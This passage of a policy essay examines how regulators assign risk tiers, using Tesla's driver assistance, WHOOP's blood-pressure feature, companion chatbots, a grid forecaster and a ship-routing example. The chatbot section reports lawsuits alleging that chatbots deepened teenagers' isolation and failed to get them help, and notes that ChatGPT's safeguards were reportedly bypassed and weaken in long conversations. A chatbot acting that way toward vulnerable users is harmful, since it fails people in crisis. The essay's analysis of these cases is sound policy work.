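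The DMV instead challenged Tesla's advertising. Tesla's website had said that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative law judge's finding that the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the dealer suspension.

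Tesla replied that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem", according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). It had already added "Supervised" to FSD's name. By 17 February 2026 it had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that it would keep its licences. On 13 February, Tesla had sued to overturn the finding, complaining that the state had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Complied With California Regulators, Then Sued Them Anyway* (2026).

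Tesla had in effect been using two labels, one for customers that implied the cars could drive themselves and one for regulators that described a Level 2 system. The DMV objected only to the customer label. Its finding supports the Level 2 label, since it concluded that the cars could not drive themselves when the advertisements ran "and cannot now". More accurate names may make some drivers pay more attention, but they did not lead to any test miles or a safety case for FSD, because a truthfully labelled Level 2 system needs neither.

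### Crashes with the system switched on

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas equipped with FSD. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to a Xinhua report that Sina Auto republished as *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the reports, a car had entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

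On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 reportedly using driver assistance ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman standing inside, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). She had not bought the car or agreed to supervise it. NHTSA opened a special investigation, one of nearly 50 since 2016 into Tesla crashes involving such systems, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deadly crashes in partly redacted federal records.

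A system can be on during a crash without having caused it, and these counts are not rates. Unaided drivers also run red lights, and comparing them with FSD would require knowing how many miles each had driven on similar roads, in similar cars and weather.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found a driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22. The driver had Autopilot on and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal. Courts can therefore make a carmaker pay heavily for a Level 2 system's part in a death, but only after the death has happened.

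Even if Level 2 is the right level for FSD, there is a good case that California's rules leave a gap. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 60 metres in the two seconds a driver might need to notice a mistake and react. The rules rely on drivers to catch these mistakes in time but don't require the maker to show that ordinary drivers can. Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots when it rated MCAS.

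### WHOOP's blood-pressure estimates

In 2025 the fitness-band maker WHOOP was selling a feature called Blood Pressure Insights, which estimates the wearer's blood pressure each morning. According to WHOOP, the user first calibrates the band with an ordinary cuff, and a model trained on more than 32,000 nights of sleep then makes the estimate from heart rate and blood flow. The company called the feature "a wellness feature, not a medical device".

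The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA also leaves alone other "general wellness" products if their makers intend them only for wellness and they are low risk. This policy therefore considers both intended use and possible consequences.

In its *Warning Letter* (July 2025), the FDA told WHOOP that its feature failed both. On use, the agency noted that the company's website promised "medical-grade" insights and that the app showed readings on a green, yellow and orange gauge. Some customers were using the feature to monitor high blood pressure despite WHOOP's disclaimers. The FDA's main argument was that a blood-pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, which would make the feature a medical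 device however WHOOP described it.

The FDA described how a wrong reading from WHOOP's blood pressure feature could hurt someone. A person with hypertension could get falsely low readings and feel reassured. If a doctor's cuff then showed a high figure, both might put it down to nerves at the clinic. Treatment could start late or never, and the person could have a stroke or a heart attack. Because hypertension often has no symptoms, the wearer may have no other sign that the band is wrong. The FDA did not report any injuries from the feature.

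WHOOP disagreed and kept the feature on, according to Bloomberg's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). WHOOP's *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature* argued that the FDA's position was inconsistent with the 2016 law and that the agency had never questioned the feature's accuracy. The letter indeed cited no test of the band, but the FDA's complaint was that WHOOP had started selling the feature without submitting evidence for review. In September, the FDA's *Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025) warned the public that such devices "are not low risk".

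Less than four months later, FDA changed its policy. Under *General Wellness* (2026), published on 6 January, a wearable that estimates blood pressure can be a wellness product. The guidance gives the example of a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure, and requires that the maker has validated the blood-pressure values. Small differences in wording or design can still move a product into the medical tier.

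| Wellness product | Medical device |
|---|---|
| Shows blood pressure beside sleep and recovery | Refers to hypertension |
| Suggests that seeing a doctor may be helpful | Recommends a treatment |
| Makes no claim to clinical accuracy | Claims to be "medical grade" |
| Estimates blood sugar with a light sensor, for interest in diet | Estimates it with tiny needles, for the same purpose |

The last row shows how the FDA now judges risk. The agency asks whether a product pierces the skin, whether it is implanted, and whether its technology could be unsafe without specific controls, as lasers can. A product with a needle does not count as low-risk, even if the needle is too small to hurt much, and whatever the label says. A product can still count as low-risk if a false reading could persuade someone to skip the doctor, although the FDA tries to reduce that danger by requiring validation.

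The FDA's new guidance left the method of validation largely to the makers. At a town hall, FDA officials said there were no specific requirements and that the agency might ask for a summary if a company did not publish its results. They also said a band could alert the wearer at a recognised clinical threshold, as long as the alert did not state the number or the disease.

The choice of method matters because a low average error can hide the errors that do harm. Suppose nine of ten users have an upper blood-pressure reading of 118 and the tenth has 150. A band that always showed 121 would be off by less than 6 points on average, yet it would falsely reassure the one person who needs treatment. A model trained mainly on healthy people could make a milder version of this mistake by underestimating high readings.

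In its *Closeout Letter* (June 2026), the FDA told WHOOP that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified". It cited both the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the product and its labelling, but did not list those changes.

Lawyers interpret the reversal differently. Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices* presents it as a return to the policy's proper focus on intended use. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) calls it a "course correction" and raises the question of whether any measurement is still medical by nature. Under the FDA's 2025 reasoning, WHOOP had made an application error. Under the 2026 policy, the modified band is in the correct tier, so anyone still convinced by the agency's earlier account of the danger would have to call that placement a coverage gap.

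I would be wrong to assume, though, that the heavier tier makes a wearable reliable.

Apple's hypertension alert has FDA clearance. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that it flagged only 41 per cent of people with undiagnosed hypertension in a clinical study. In a separate study, careful measurements in a doctor's office detected 71 per cent of cases.

Such a device can still do more good than harm. If 410 of 1,000 people with undiagnosed hypertension get an alert, and 30 per cent of those 410 go on to get treatment, the device has helped 123 people. It would do net harm only if more than 123 of the 590 who got no alert, about one in five, felt reassured and missed treatment they would otherwise have had. Keeping wearables off the market would therefore leave some people untreated, and the balance of benefit and harm depends on how people react to getting no alert.

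### Companion chatbots

The 2026 wellness guidance does not directly address chatbots, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* lists wellness chatbots among the products whose status is unclear. Companion chatbots are even less likely to fall under medical rules, because their makers usually offer them as entertainment or companionship.

Character.AI let people talk with invented characters and displayed a notice that everything they said was made up. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with one of these characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Other families also sued, including the family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued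 OpenAI over his death. He had used ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers as a general assistant, not a companion.

The families argue that the chatbots deepened their children's isolation and failed to get them help. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. The company said that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had violated the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. OpenAI had also acknowledged that those safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

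Causation is hard to establish from individual cases. Suppose a service has a million teenage users in an age group where 1 in 10,000 dies by suicide each year. About 100 of its users would die by suicide each year even if the service had no effect, and many would have left behind chats about their distress. Lonely or depressed teenagers may also be more likely to seek out a companion chatbot, which would raise the number further. The companies could still be at fault, since a product can contribute to one death while preventing another. Full chat records help because they show what the chatbot wrote when a person might have stepped in.

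In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations, and declined at that stage to rule that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats that November. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

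These deaths happened in the United States, where the AI Act does not apply. In the EU, a companion chatbot is generally subject only to the Act's transparency duties. Telling users that they are talking to an AI helps keep them from mistaking it for a person, but it does little for a teenager who knows the character is software and grows attached anyway.

Article 5 of the Act also bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age or disability, if they materially distort the person's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a provider cannot escape it by stating a harmless purpose. But an authority would have to prove exploitation, distortion and likely harm. Between this ban and a simple notice, the Act has no tier that would require a provider to test how its companion chatbot responds to a child in distress.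 If the families are right about the danger, this is a coverage gap, because a provider that classified its product correctly would still not have to run such a test.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a user's social needs, so operators cannot avoid the law just by calling the product entertainment. Operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide, and must regularly remind users they know are minors that they are talking to AI and should take breaks. The law excludes some bots, including those used only for customer service. It covers only one kind of product, but it applies before anyone has to prove in court what caused a death.

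### Why incident counts can mislead

The European Commission's review of reported incidents provides some information on how many recorded harms come from systems in each of the AI Act's tiers. But its cases came mostly from the media, so its counts cannot be used to measure how much harm each tier causes.

The tiers also affect which injuries get recorded. Suppose systems in a heavy tier and a light tier each injure 100 people a year. Heavy-tier providers must report injuries, so 80 reach the database. Light-tier providers have no such duty, so the database includes only the 10 that journalists find. The heavy tier then accounts for 89 per cent of recorded injuries, and a regulator could conclude that the tiers were well drawn. An analyst could correct the counts by dividing each by the share of injuries recorded (80 / 0.8 = 100 and 10 / 0.1 = 100), but that share is usually unknown for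 the light tier.

A lack of reported injuries or malfunctions would be weak evidence that WHOOP's feature is safe. Makers of medical devices must report certain injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, but the agency does not intend to enforce that duty for low-risk wellness products. If a falsely low reading contributes to a stroke five years later, the patient and the doctor may never connect the two.

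Press coverage can distort the numbers in the other direction. A teenager's death after months of talking to a chatbot is likely to make the news, and the conversations may survive as evidence. Journalists are much less likely to hear about someone a chatbot persuaded to call a doctor. A database built from news stories may therefore make chatbots look more dangerous than wearables even if they are less dangerous.

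Driver assistance has better records because NHTSA does not limit its reporting rule to higher levels of automation. Since 2021 it has required carmakers to report certain serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use shortly before the impact. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) tries to trace deadly crashes through Tesla's filings, but redactions limit what outsiders can learn from them. Cars that send data back to the manufacturer produce more reports than cars that don't, so a carmaker with good telemetry can look worse than a rival that knows less about its own crashes.

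A reporting duty of this kind costs far less than a full set of high-risk requirements, and a regulator could apply it to systems in a light tier to find out whether they belong there. Shipping already has part of such a duty, because an international rule has required ships' masters to report containers lost at sea since January 2026, but they do not have to name the software that suggested the route.

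## Whether tiers should count indirect harm

A wrong blood-pressure reading hurts nobody until someone skips a visit to the doctor, and a wrong route hurts nobody until a ship sails it. The harm is indirect because it reaches people through somebody's decision. The case for counting such harm when setting tiers rests on four claims:

1. Risk tiers exist to match duties to the harm a system could do.
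2. A system's label does not determine that harm.
3. Someone can judge the harm well enough before people start using the system.
4. Judging it costs less than missing it.

### Labels and the purpose of tiers

According to Gasiola and colleagues, the AI Act's tiers reflect the harm a system may do, the benefits of its purpose, how far regulation would reduce the risk, and what regulation would cost companies and authorities. For example, the Act bans software that infers employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, even though the software may be just as intrusive in those cases.

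Duties should therefore match the harm they could prevent at a reasonable cost, which corrects the first claim. A regulator still has to look at consequences to work that out. The router's benefit is lower fuel bills, and testing the software in simulated storms would not take that away.

A defender of labels can also point out that people tend to use a product roughly as its maker describes it. A nurse is less likely to rely on a "reference tool for staff training" at the bedside than on a "dose calculator". The label is therefore easy-to-get evidence of how people will use a system, but poor evidence of what happens when the output is wrong. Container lines use the example router to save fuel, as the brochure suggests, and that use brings the danger from storms.

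### Judging harm in advance

The third claim is harder to defend. Gasiola and colleagues warn that measuring a probability can require searching billions of records, running simulations and tracing effects far downstream, which small companies can least afford. Some disasters are too rare for anyone to measure their frequency. Irigoyen and colleagues found that methods for assessing AI risk are often theoretical or specific to one field, and not thoroughly tested in different kinds of organisation. Boeing rated the danger of MCAS too low despite decades of experience.

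For physical harm, a regulator can start with the easier question of whether a credible failure could kill anyone and, if so, roughly how many people.

The regulator can then treat missing data as a reason for caution. If a system has completed n voyages without an accident, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its accident rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 safe voyages, that limit is 1 in 1,000. Gasiola and colleagues mention upper limits of this kind as one way to handle uncertainty. Using them would remove a motive for "risk hacking", because a provider that collected little data would get a high estimate of risk instead of zero.

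If tiers are set by the worst credible result, there is no obvious point at which to stop tracing indirect harm. A late calendar reminder could make an engineer miss an inspection, and a bridge could then collapse. A scheme that counts indirect harm needs some way to exclude software like the calendar.

### The grid forecaster

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 draw a line based on causal distance, the number of steps between a system's error and the harm. Their last electricity example is an AI system that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand on the grid, for instance over 15-minute intervals, while a human worker supervises it. The forecasts help staff plan operations and influence traders.

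The European Commission accepts that a malfunction in the forecaster could mislead people inside and outside the company and cause poor decisions about which power stations to run. This could "affect grid stability" and disrupt the electricity supply. The Commission still leaves the forecaster out of the high-risk tier "due to lack of a direct link between the system and potential harm".

Suppose the system forecasts a shortfall of 300 megawatts, so the operator keeps 500 in reserve. The real shortfall is 800. Automatic equipment disconnects a district to protect the rest of the grid, and a man there who depends on a home ventilator dies when its battery runs out.

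There are good reasons against attributing this to the forecaster. The operator could have noticed that the forecast looked odd and kept more in reserve. The automatic equipment prevented a wider blackout, and the Commission wants anyone classifying an infrastructure system to consider such backups. The provider also had no control over the ventilator's battery. If the forecaster is high-risk, someone could argue similarly that the weather forecast it uses, or the program that schedules the operator's shifts, is high-risk too.

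But the number of steps is a poor measure of the danger. What matters is the chance that an error gets through all of them:

P(harm) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance that the error passes one step, given that it has passed the earlier ones. A chain of five people who each let through 90 per cent of errors is much more dangerous than a chain of two who each let through 10 per cent, because an error reaches the end of the longer chain 59 per cent of the time and the end of the shorter one 1 per cent of the time.

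The people in the chain may also make the same mistake. If the grid's planners and the traders use the same forecast, the traders are unlikely to correct the planners' error and may add to it.

The Commission also applies its line inconsistently. Its high-risk examples include a live translation tool for transport staff and a system that predicts sewage overflows, even though both can have an effect only through people who act on their output. It leaves out a system that warns of power cuts, partly because a false warning would not cause a power cut. However, a missed warning could leave the operator unprepared.

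The forecaster may still belong in a light tier, but a better reason than its indirect link to harm would be that the operator always keeps enough reserve to cover the forecaster's worst credible error. An inspector could check the reserve, whereas people can argue indefinitely about whether a link is "direct".

### Whether a person's decision breaks the chain

Courts sometimes decide that an earlier mistake did not legally cause a harm because a person's free and informed choice came between them. This can be a fair way to assign blame. But a regulator who sets a tier before any accident has to predict how often people will stop an error before it causes harm.

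Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, makes people worse at this. They may follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

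| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every radiologist was free to reject the suggestions. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The figures do not estimate how often radiologists miss errors in practice, because the product was simulated and its error rate of 12 in 40 is much higher than a hospital should accept.

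A second experiment found a much smaller effect. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI advice. In about 7 per cent of cases, an expert abandoned a correct estimate because of wrong advice. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common. The experts performed better overall with the AI, so a hospital that removed it to avoid automation bias could do more harm than good.

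Advice can also influence people who do not accept it. Rosbach and colleagues describe a standard measure called the weight of advice:

ω = (F − I) / (A − I)

I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final decision. Suppose a ship's master would have passed 200 miles from a storm, but the router recommends a route that passes 60 miles from it. He thinks this is too close and chooses 130 miles as a compromise. His weight of advice is (130 − 200) / (60 − 200) = 0.5. A record of accepted and rejected routes would list the recommended route as rejected, yet the ship passes 70 miles closer to the storm than it would have without the advice. An earlier study that Rosbach and colleagues cite found an average weight of about 0.54 among family doctors who used AI to assess the risk of cancer.

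The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. In another experiment, wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were with no advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

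Other evidence suggests that people resist bad advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy to identify a military target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to misplaced trust or distrust than a comparison group of 702 members of the public. Their training may explain the difference, although the researchers say they cannot prove it. The experiment was a voluntary survey, so no lives depended on the answers.

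Judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations at first, then gradually returned to their earlier practice, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A provider's measurement of reliance in the first month could therefore be too high or too low a year later.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes written with and without a chatbot's help in a hospital trial. A program trained to tell the notes apart did little better than chance, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, which gives some reassurance about everyday use. However, the comparison did not test whether they would catch a mistake. If the chatbot's assessments usually matched their own, their notes would look much the same whether or not they had checked its output.

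People can also make things worse by rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The crew overrode the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

A person who can reject an AI's advice may therefore not be a reliable safeguard. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that people rely less blindly on AI when checking its answer is easier than doing the task themselves, or when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations can increase over-reliance.

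A provider that wants credit for human review could measure how often reviewers catch errors. Suppose the router's provider gives 40 masters ten routes each in a simulator, and one of the ten relies on a storm position that is 12 hours old. If 30 masters reject that route, the regulator could assume that masters stop about three-quarters of such errors. It should assume a lower share for a tired master at night, unless the provider tests those conditions too.

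### Four tests on hard cases

If causal distance is a poor test, a regulator needs another. The table applies four alternatives to a weather model, a spreadsheet, a navigation app, the grid forecaster and the router.

| System | Worst credible result | Expected reliance | Time to notice and correct an error | Independent backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model that supplies many other products | Many deaths in an unexpected storm | Heavy, often by people who do not know they use it | Hours or days | Other models, satellites and human forecasters |
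| Hospital spreadsheet for drug doses | Death of a patient | Almost total | Minutes, if anyone looks | A pharmacist or a limit on the pump, in some hospitals |
| Navigation app that directs a driver to a collapsed bridge | Death of everyone in the car | Heavy on unfamiliar roads | Seconds | Barriers and signs, if they are still standing |
| Grid forecaster | Power cuts, with some deaths | Depends on the operator | Minutes or hours | Reserves and automatic protection |
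| Example router | Loss of a ship with about 25 people | Depends on the master | Hours or a day | An official forecast, if the master reads it |

If severity alone sets the tier, every system in the table falls in the top one. A music recommender would stay out of that tier, but a well-protected grid forecaster would be grouped with a router whose users check no other source.

Someone has to specify a use before applying any of the tests, as the spreadsheet example shows. The company that makes the spreadsheet program cannot know which customers will use it to calculate drug doses, and people rely on its arithmetic almost completely whether they are dosing patients or planning a party. Putting the whole program in the heavy tier would make little sense. The hospital can assess its own dosing sheet because it knows who enters the data and what the pump will do with the result. Consequence-based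 tiers therefore still depend on what a system is for, but the provider's description of that use does not have to be final.

The weather model raises a similar problem. Its developer can measure how often it misplaces storms and publish the results, but does not know which ships or farms will depend on it. A rule could reasonably require the developer to report those errors and leave the router's provider to assess what they mean for a ship. If the developer had to assess every downstream use, it might stop supplying the forecasts.

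The navigation app leaves the least time for correction. Suppose a driver is following it towards a drop at 80 kilometres an hour at night, and her headlights show 60 metres of road. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react, she travels 33 metres before braking and another 35 metres before stopping on a dry road. She needs 68 metres to stop, so the car goes over the edge. She was free to ignore the app, but she had no reason to until it was too late. A solid barrier would have saved her even though the app was wrong.

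This is a strong case for counting indirect harm, but a weak one for applying a full set of high-risk duties to every map. If each correction needed a lengthy check, the map could show a collapsed bridge as open for longer. A narrower duty to act quickly on reports of closed roads would address the danger more directly. The driver's freedom to ignore the directions would be a poor excuse for a provider that had received such a report months earlier and done nothing.

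The time available to correct an error can also be misleading. A master may have a day to turn away from a storm, but he can use that time only once something alerts him. If the router's email looks normal, the day can pass without anyone checking. A regulator should count the time from the first sign of trouble that the user is likely to notice.

Whether a system has an independent backup is the best test for separating the hard cases. The operator's reserves protect the grid even if nobody notices that a forecast is wrong, as long as the operator did not size them using the same forecast. An official storm warning protects the ship only if the master reads it and changes course, so the reserves should count for much more as a backup.

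### Schemes that combine the tests

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, propose classifying AI systems by realistic scenarios instead of broad fields of use. They wrote about drafts of the AI Act and borrowed their method from research on climate change. It breaks risk into four parts, which for the router would include:

- Hazard: outdated storm data, and a ship model that has learned from few storms.
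- Exposure: the crew, the cargo and the sea around the ship.
- Vulnerability: a master who checks no other forecast, or lifeboats unsuitable for heavy seas.
- Response: official warnings, crew training and any software that blocks dangerous routes.

An assessor also considers how these factors combine. Getting a storm's location wrong is worse if the router also predicts the ship's rolling poorly, because the route is then based on errors about both the waves and how the ship will behave in them. Existing safeguards lower the assessed risk, so the same router could be in different tiers on different ships.

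The assessor then rates severity and likelihood and looks up the tier in a matrix. Harm in the top class, "major", is limited risk at a likelihood of up to 20 per cent, high risk at 20 to 40 per cent, and unacceptable above that. The router's tier depends heavily on which event the assessor chooses.

Suppose 1,000 ships each use the router for 30 voyages a year, and it causes the loss of a ship on 1 voyage in a million.

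| Event | Probability | Tier in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| The router causes a loss on a given voyage | 0.0001% | Limited |
| It causes at least one loss in a year | 3% | Limited |
| It causes at least one loss in 10 years | 26% | High |
| It causes at least one loss in 20 years | 45% | Unacceptable |

The router is equally dangerous in all four rows. A provider would naturally choose the row for a single voyage, and in the limited tier its main duty might be to tell masters that they are using AI. Novelli and colleagues present the matrix as an illustration and accept that others might fill it in differently. But any such matrix needs a rule for the period and the number of users. Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several definitions, which would at least show the regulator how much the result depends on the definition.

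Novelli and colleagues then check whether the tier is proportionate, using a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

W = (I × Wₓ) / (C × Wᵧ)

I is how much the tier interferes with the value the system serves, and C is how important it is to protect the competing value in this scenario. Wₓ and Wᵧ are the general weights of the two values. The suggested scores for I are 1 for minimal risk, 2 for limited, 4 for high and 16 for unacceptable. A result between 1 and 4 means the rules are proportionate. Below 1 they are too soft, and above 4 they are too strict.

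For the router, the two values are cheaper shipping and the crew's safety. If C and both weights are 4, the limited tier scores 0.5, the high-risk tier scores 1 and a ban scores 4. The formula rejects the limited tier but accepts both the high-risk tier, which requires testing, and the ban. If safety has a weight of 16, only the ban passes. That result is absurd, because tests and a simple backup could make the router much safer. An earlier step in the method would avoid it by selecting the less restrictive of two equally suitable measures. Even so, the scores look more precise than the judgements behind them. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fix compulsory values for rights in advance.

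The four-part description of the danger is more useful than the final score. An assessor using it would ask about the master's other forecasts and the ship's lifeboats. The EU's list of uses prompts neither question. The assessor would also notice if a backup relied on the same storm data as the router.

Gasiola and colleagues favour using their severity-first method and weighing the remaining risk against the system's benefits and the cost of the rules. The router would pass the severity threshold because it could contribute to the loss of a whole crew. Its low accident rate might then justify lighter duties, but the router would still be examined. They argue that the AI Act already follows this order in part, because legislators chose severe uses for the list and then exempted some systems that pose little risk. The router was never on the list, so it does not receive this assessment.

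*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* assigns a system the highest tier that applies to it. This rule would put the router in a high tier without any calculation, but it would do the same to the grid forecaster, however large the operator's reserves were.

### The cost in time and false alarms

The fourth claim, that missing harm is worse than the burden of assessing it, depends on how many harmless systems the assessment flags. Novelli and colleagues concede that requiring a scenario for every system could discourage the use of AI in the short term. They suggest having the Commission name the main risk factors for each field, automating part of the assessment, and testing the method with a few deployers first. They expect more accurate tiers to save money later, but they don't measure how long an assessment takes or how often it raises a false alarm.

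Canada's questionnaire for automated government decisions shows that a scored assessment is feasible, though not that its scores are accurate. It has 51 questions about risk and 34 about safeguards, according to Irigoyen and colleagues.

A regulator could keep costs down with a short screen. For the router, the provider would answer four questions:

| Question | Answer for the router |
|---|---|
| Could a credible error kill or seriously injure someone? | Yes, by sending a ship into a storm |
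| Will users often act on the output without checking it? | Probably, on some ships |
| Will they notice an error in time to correct it? | Not reliably. A ship at 18 knots covers 108 nautical miles between the six-hourly emails |
| Would an independent backup stop the harm even if nobody noticed? | No |

Given these answers, the router would need a full scenario assessment. The provider could change the last answer for storms by adding the program that blocks routes too close to an official storm position, but the assessment would have to cover violent rolling in moderate waves separately.

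Suppose providers screen 1,000 unlisted AI products, of which 20 are dangerous. Each screening takes four hours at €75 an hour. The providers find 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag 98 of the 980 harmless products. Each of the 116 flagged products then gets a two-week assessment that costs €6,000, and these assessments clear all the harmless ones. The total cost is about €1 million, or about €55,000 for each dangerous product found.

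The second stage is worth having because 84 per cent of the flags are false alarms. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. At that rate, putting the 98 harmless products straight into the heavy tier would waste between €2.3 million and €4 million. The total could exceed €21 million if each provider faced the first-year costs that the appliedAI Institute for Europe quoted for a small firm.

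For the router itself, assessment is worth the cost if the assumed accident rate is about right. With 30,000 voyages a year, one loss per million voyages and €200 million for each ship and its cargo, the expected loss is €6 million a year, not counting the crew. A heavy tier that cost €40,400 would pay for itself by preventing less than 1 per cent of that loss. If the real rate were a hundred times lower, the duties would have to prevent about two-thirds of the expected loss, and it is much less certain that they would. Nobody has good enough data to say which rate is closer. The two dangerous products that the screen missed would remain in the light tier, so a regulator would still need accident reports to find them.

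False alarms can also cause trouble at sea. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they often lead people to stop using an automated aid. If the blocking program rejected 200 routes a year and only two were dangerous, masters might start overriding it by habit. A smaller exclusion zone would reduce unnecessary detours but leave less room for error if a storm changed course. The provider would have to test that tradeoff with real crews before claiming the program as an independent backup.
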